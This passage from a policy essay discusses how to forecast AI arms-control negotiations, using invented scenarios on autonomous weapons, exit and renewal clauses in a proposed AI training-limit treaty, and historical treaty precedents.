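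Kupor argues against legislation because the same speed could make it obsolete almost at once. The argument applies equally to a table of experts' scores, which could also become outdated.

### Ranges, conditional forecasts and shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to run the model over a range of inputs. In the invented talks on autonomous weapons, actor A was the military power at 10 on a scale from no rules (0) to a ban (100). Suppose a new president or an accident could move it as far as 40. The table again assumes that governments compare a text at the weighted mean with no rules. The last column shows the strictest text that all five would accept under a consensus rule.

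| A's position | Weighted median | Weighted mean | Who signs a text at the mean | Consensus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 39.5 | B, C, D, E | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 41.2 | C, D, E | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 49.3 | A, C, D, E | 40 |

Moving A from 10 to 40 doubles the median and raises the mean by about 10 points. If A moves only to 15, the text becomes just strict enough to lose B but is still too strict for A, so the treaty has fewer members than before. At 40, A signs and B stays out. Real negotiators would probably adjust the text to keep B, but a forecaster who reported only the median would see no difference between the first two rows.

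A conditional forecast shows what would move A, which a range doesn't. An analyst might give a government a 40% chance of signing if a serious AI accident happens first and a 10% chance if none does. With a 20% chance of an accident, the overall forecast is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. If the accident happens, the analyst already has a forecast on record and can't invent an explanation afterwards. The drawback is that the number of forecasts grows quickly with each added condition. Five possible events make 32 combinations, and only one will occur, so only one of the 32 forecasts can be scored.

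Forecasting over a shorter period leaves less time for preferences to change. Senturion's forecasts extended about two years ahead. The technical change that took two years at METR's older rate would now take about 16 months on the British estimate, or 11 months on METR's faster one, so a forecast made now would have to stop at that point to allow for no more change. That may be long enough for a vote or a summit, but it is too short for most treaties, and over short periods it is even harder to forecast more accurately than the rule "nobody changes".

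Repeated measurement means asking the experts again every few months and recording how much their scores change. It would have caught the shift in American policy between 2025 and the spring of 2026. It would probably have missed the cancellation in May, because the experts could only answer from what they knew, and even White House officials believed that Sacks supported the order until he began raising concerns the night before the signing.

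### Exit and renewal clauses

Negotiators can also write treaties that allow for changes in governments' preferences. Finke observes that a government's view of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than its view of other matters, so governments will prefer agreements they can leave.

An exit clause can lead a government to sign a treaty it would otherwise refuse. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI soon proves so useful that staying out of the treaty is worth 80 to the invented government instead of 50. Staying out is then worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 = 57.5 on average, so the government refuses a permanent treaty worth 52. If it may leave once it knows how useful AI is, joining is worth 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 80 = 59, so it signs, with a 25% chance of withdrawing later. This assumes that leaving does the government no harm and that the rival doesn't use the clause too. Both assumptions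 make the clause look better than it is.

Without such a clause, leaving lawfully is difficult. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can cite an unforeseen change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a non-member state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

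Finke proposes a five-year limit on training. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, such as protection against rogue AI and catastrophic misuse. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the limit by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has yet built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond to an outsider who was catching up. Four months is also about how long AI capability takes to double, on the British estimate, and is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

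With a fixed term, forecasters know when to look for trouble. But developers who expect the limit to lapse can also prepare for that date by stockpiling chips, then start training the day it ends, as Finke acknowledges. Past renewals are only mildly encouraging. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, only days before it was due to expire in February 2021, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty has since ended.

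Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record too. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, though many members don't recognise its departure. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if nobody outside the agreement could build frontier AI, citing these disputes and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. No member could leave that treaty for about 14 years, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in time to end the treaty in 1936, the earliest date allowed, so the long lock-in delayed the naval race without changing what Japan wanted.

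### Positions that have barely moved

Forecasters can also overestimate how much governments' preferences will change. Although AI improved enormously from 2023 to 2025, Russia and China did not change their General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons during that period. The United States did change its vote, but it opposed a binding treaty throughout.

These positions had softened little by the Geneva conference of November 2026. The majority kept making concessions. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that it reduced its proposal from a protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were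 gone. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for a group that favours a treaty, but the final text supports this account.

Better AI has probably made autonomous weapons more valuable to the states that already wanted them, so new evidence may have strengthened the Russian and American positions on binding rules. Defence ministries also remain in place when presidents change. An analyst could therefore reasonably treat both positions as fixed until the CCW's experts report in 2028. Non-binding texts need a separate forecast, because both governments accepted a non-binding text in Geneva.
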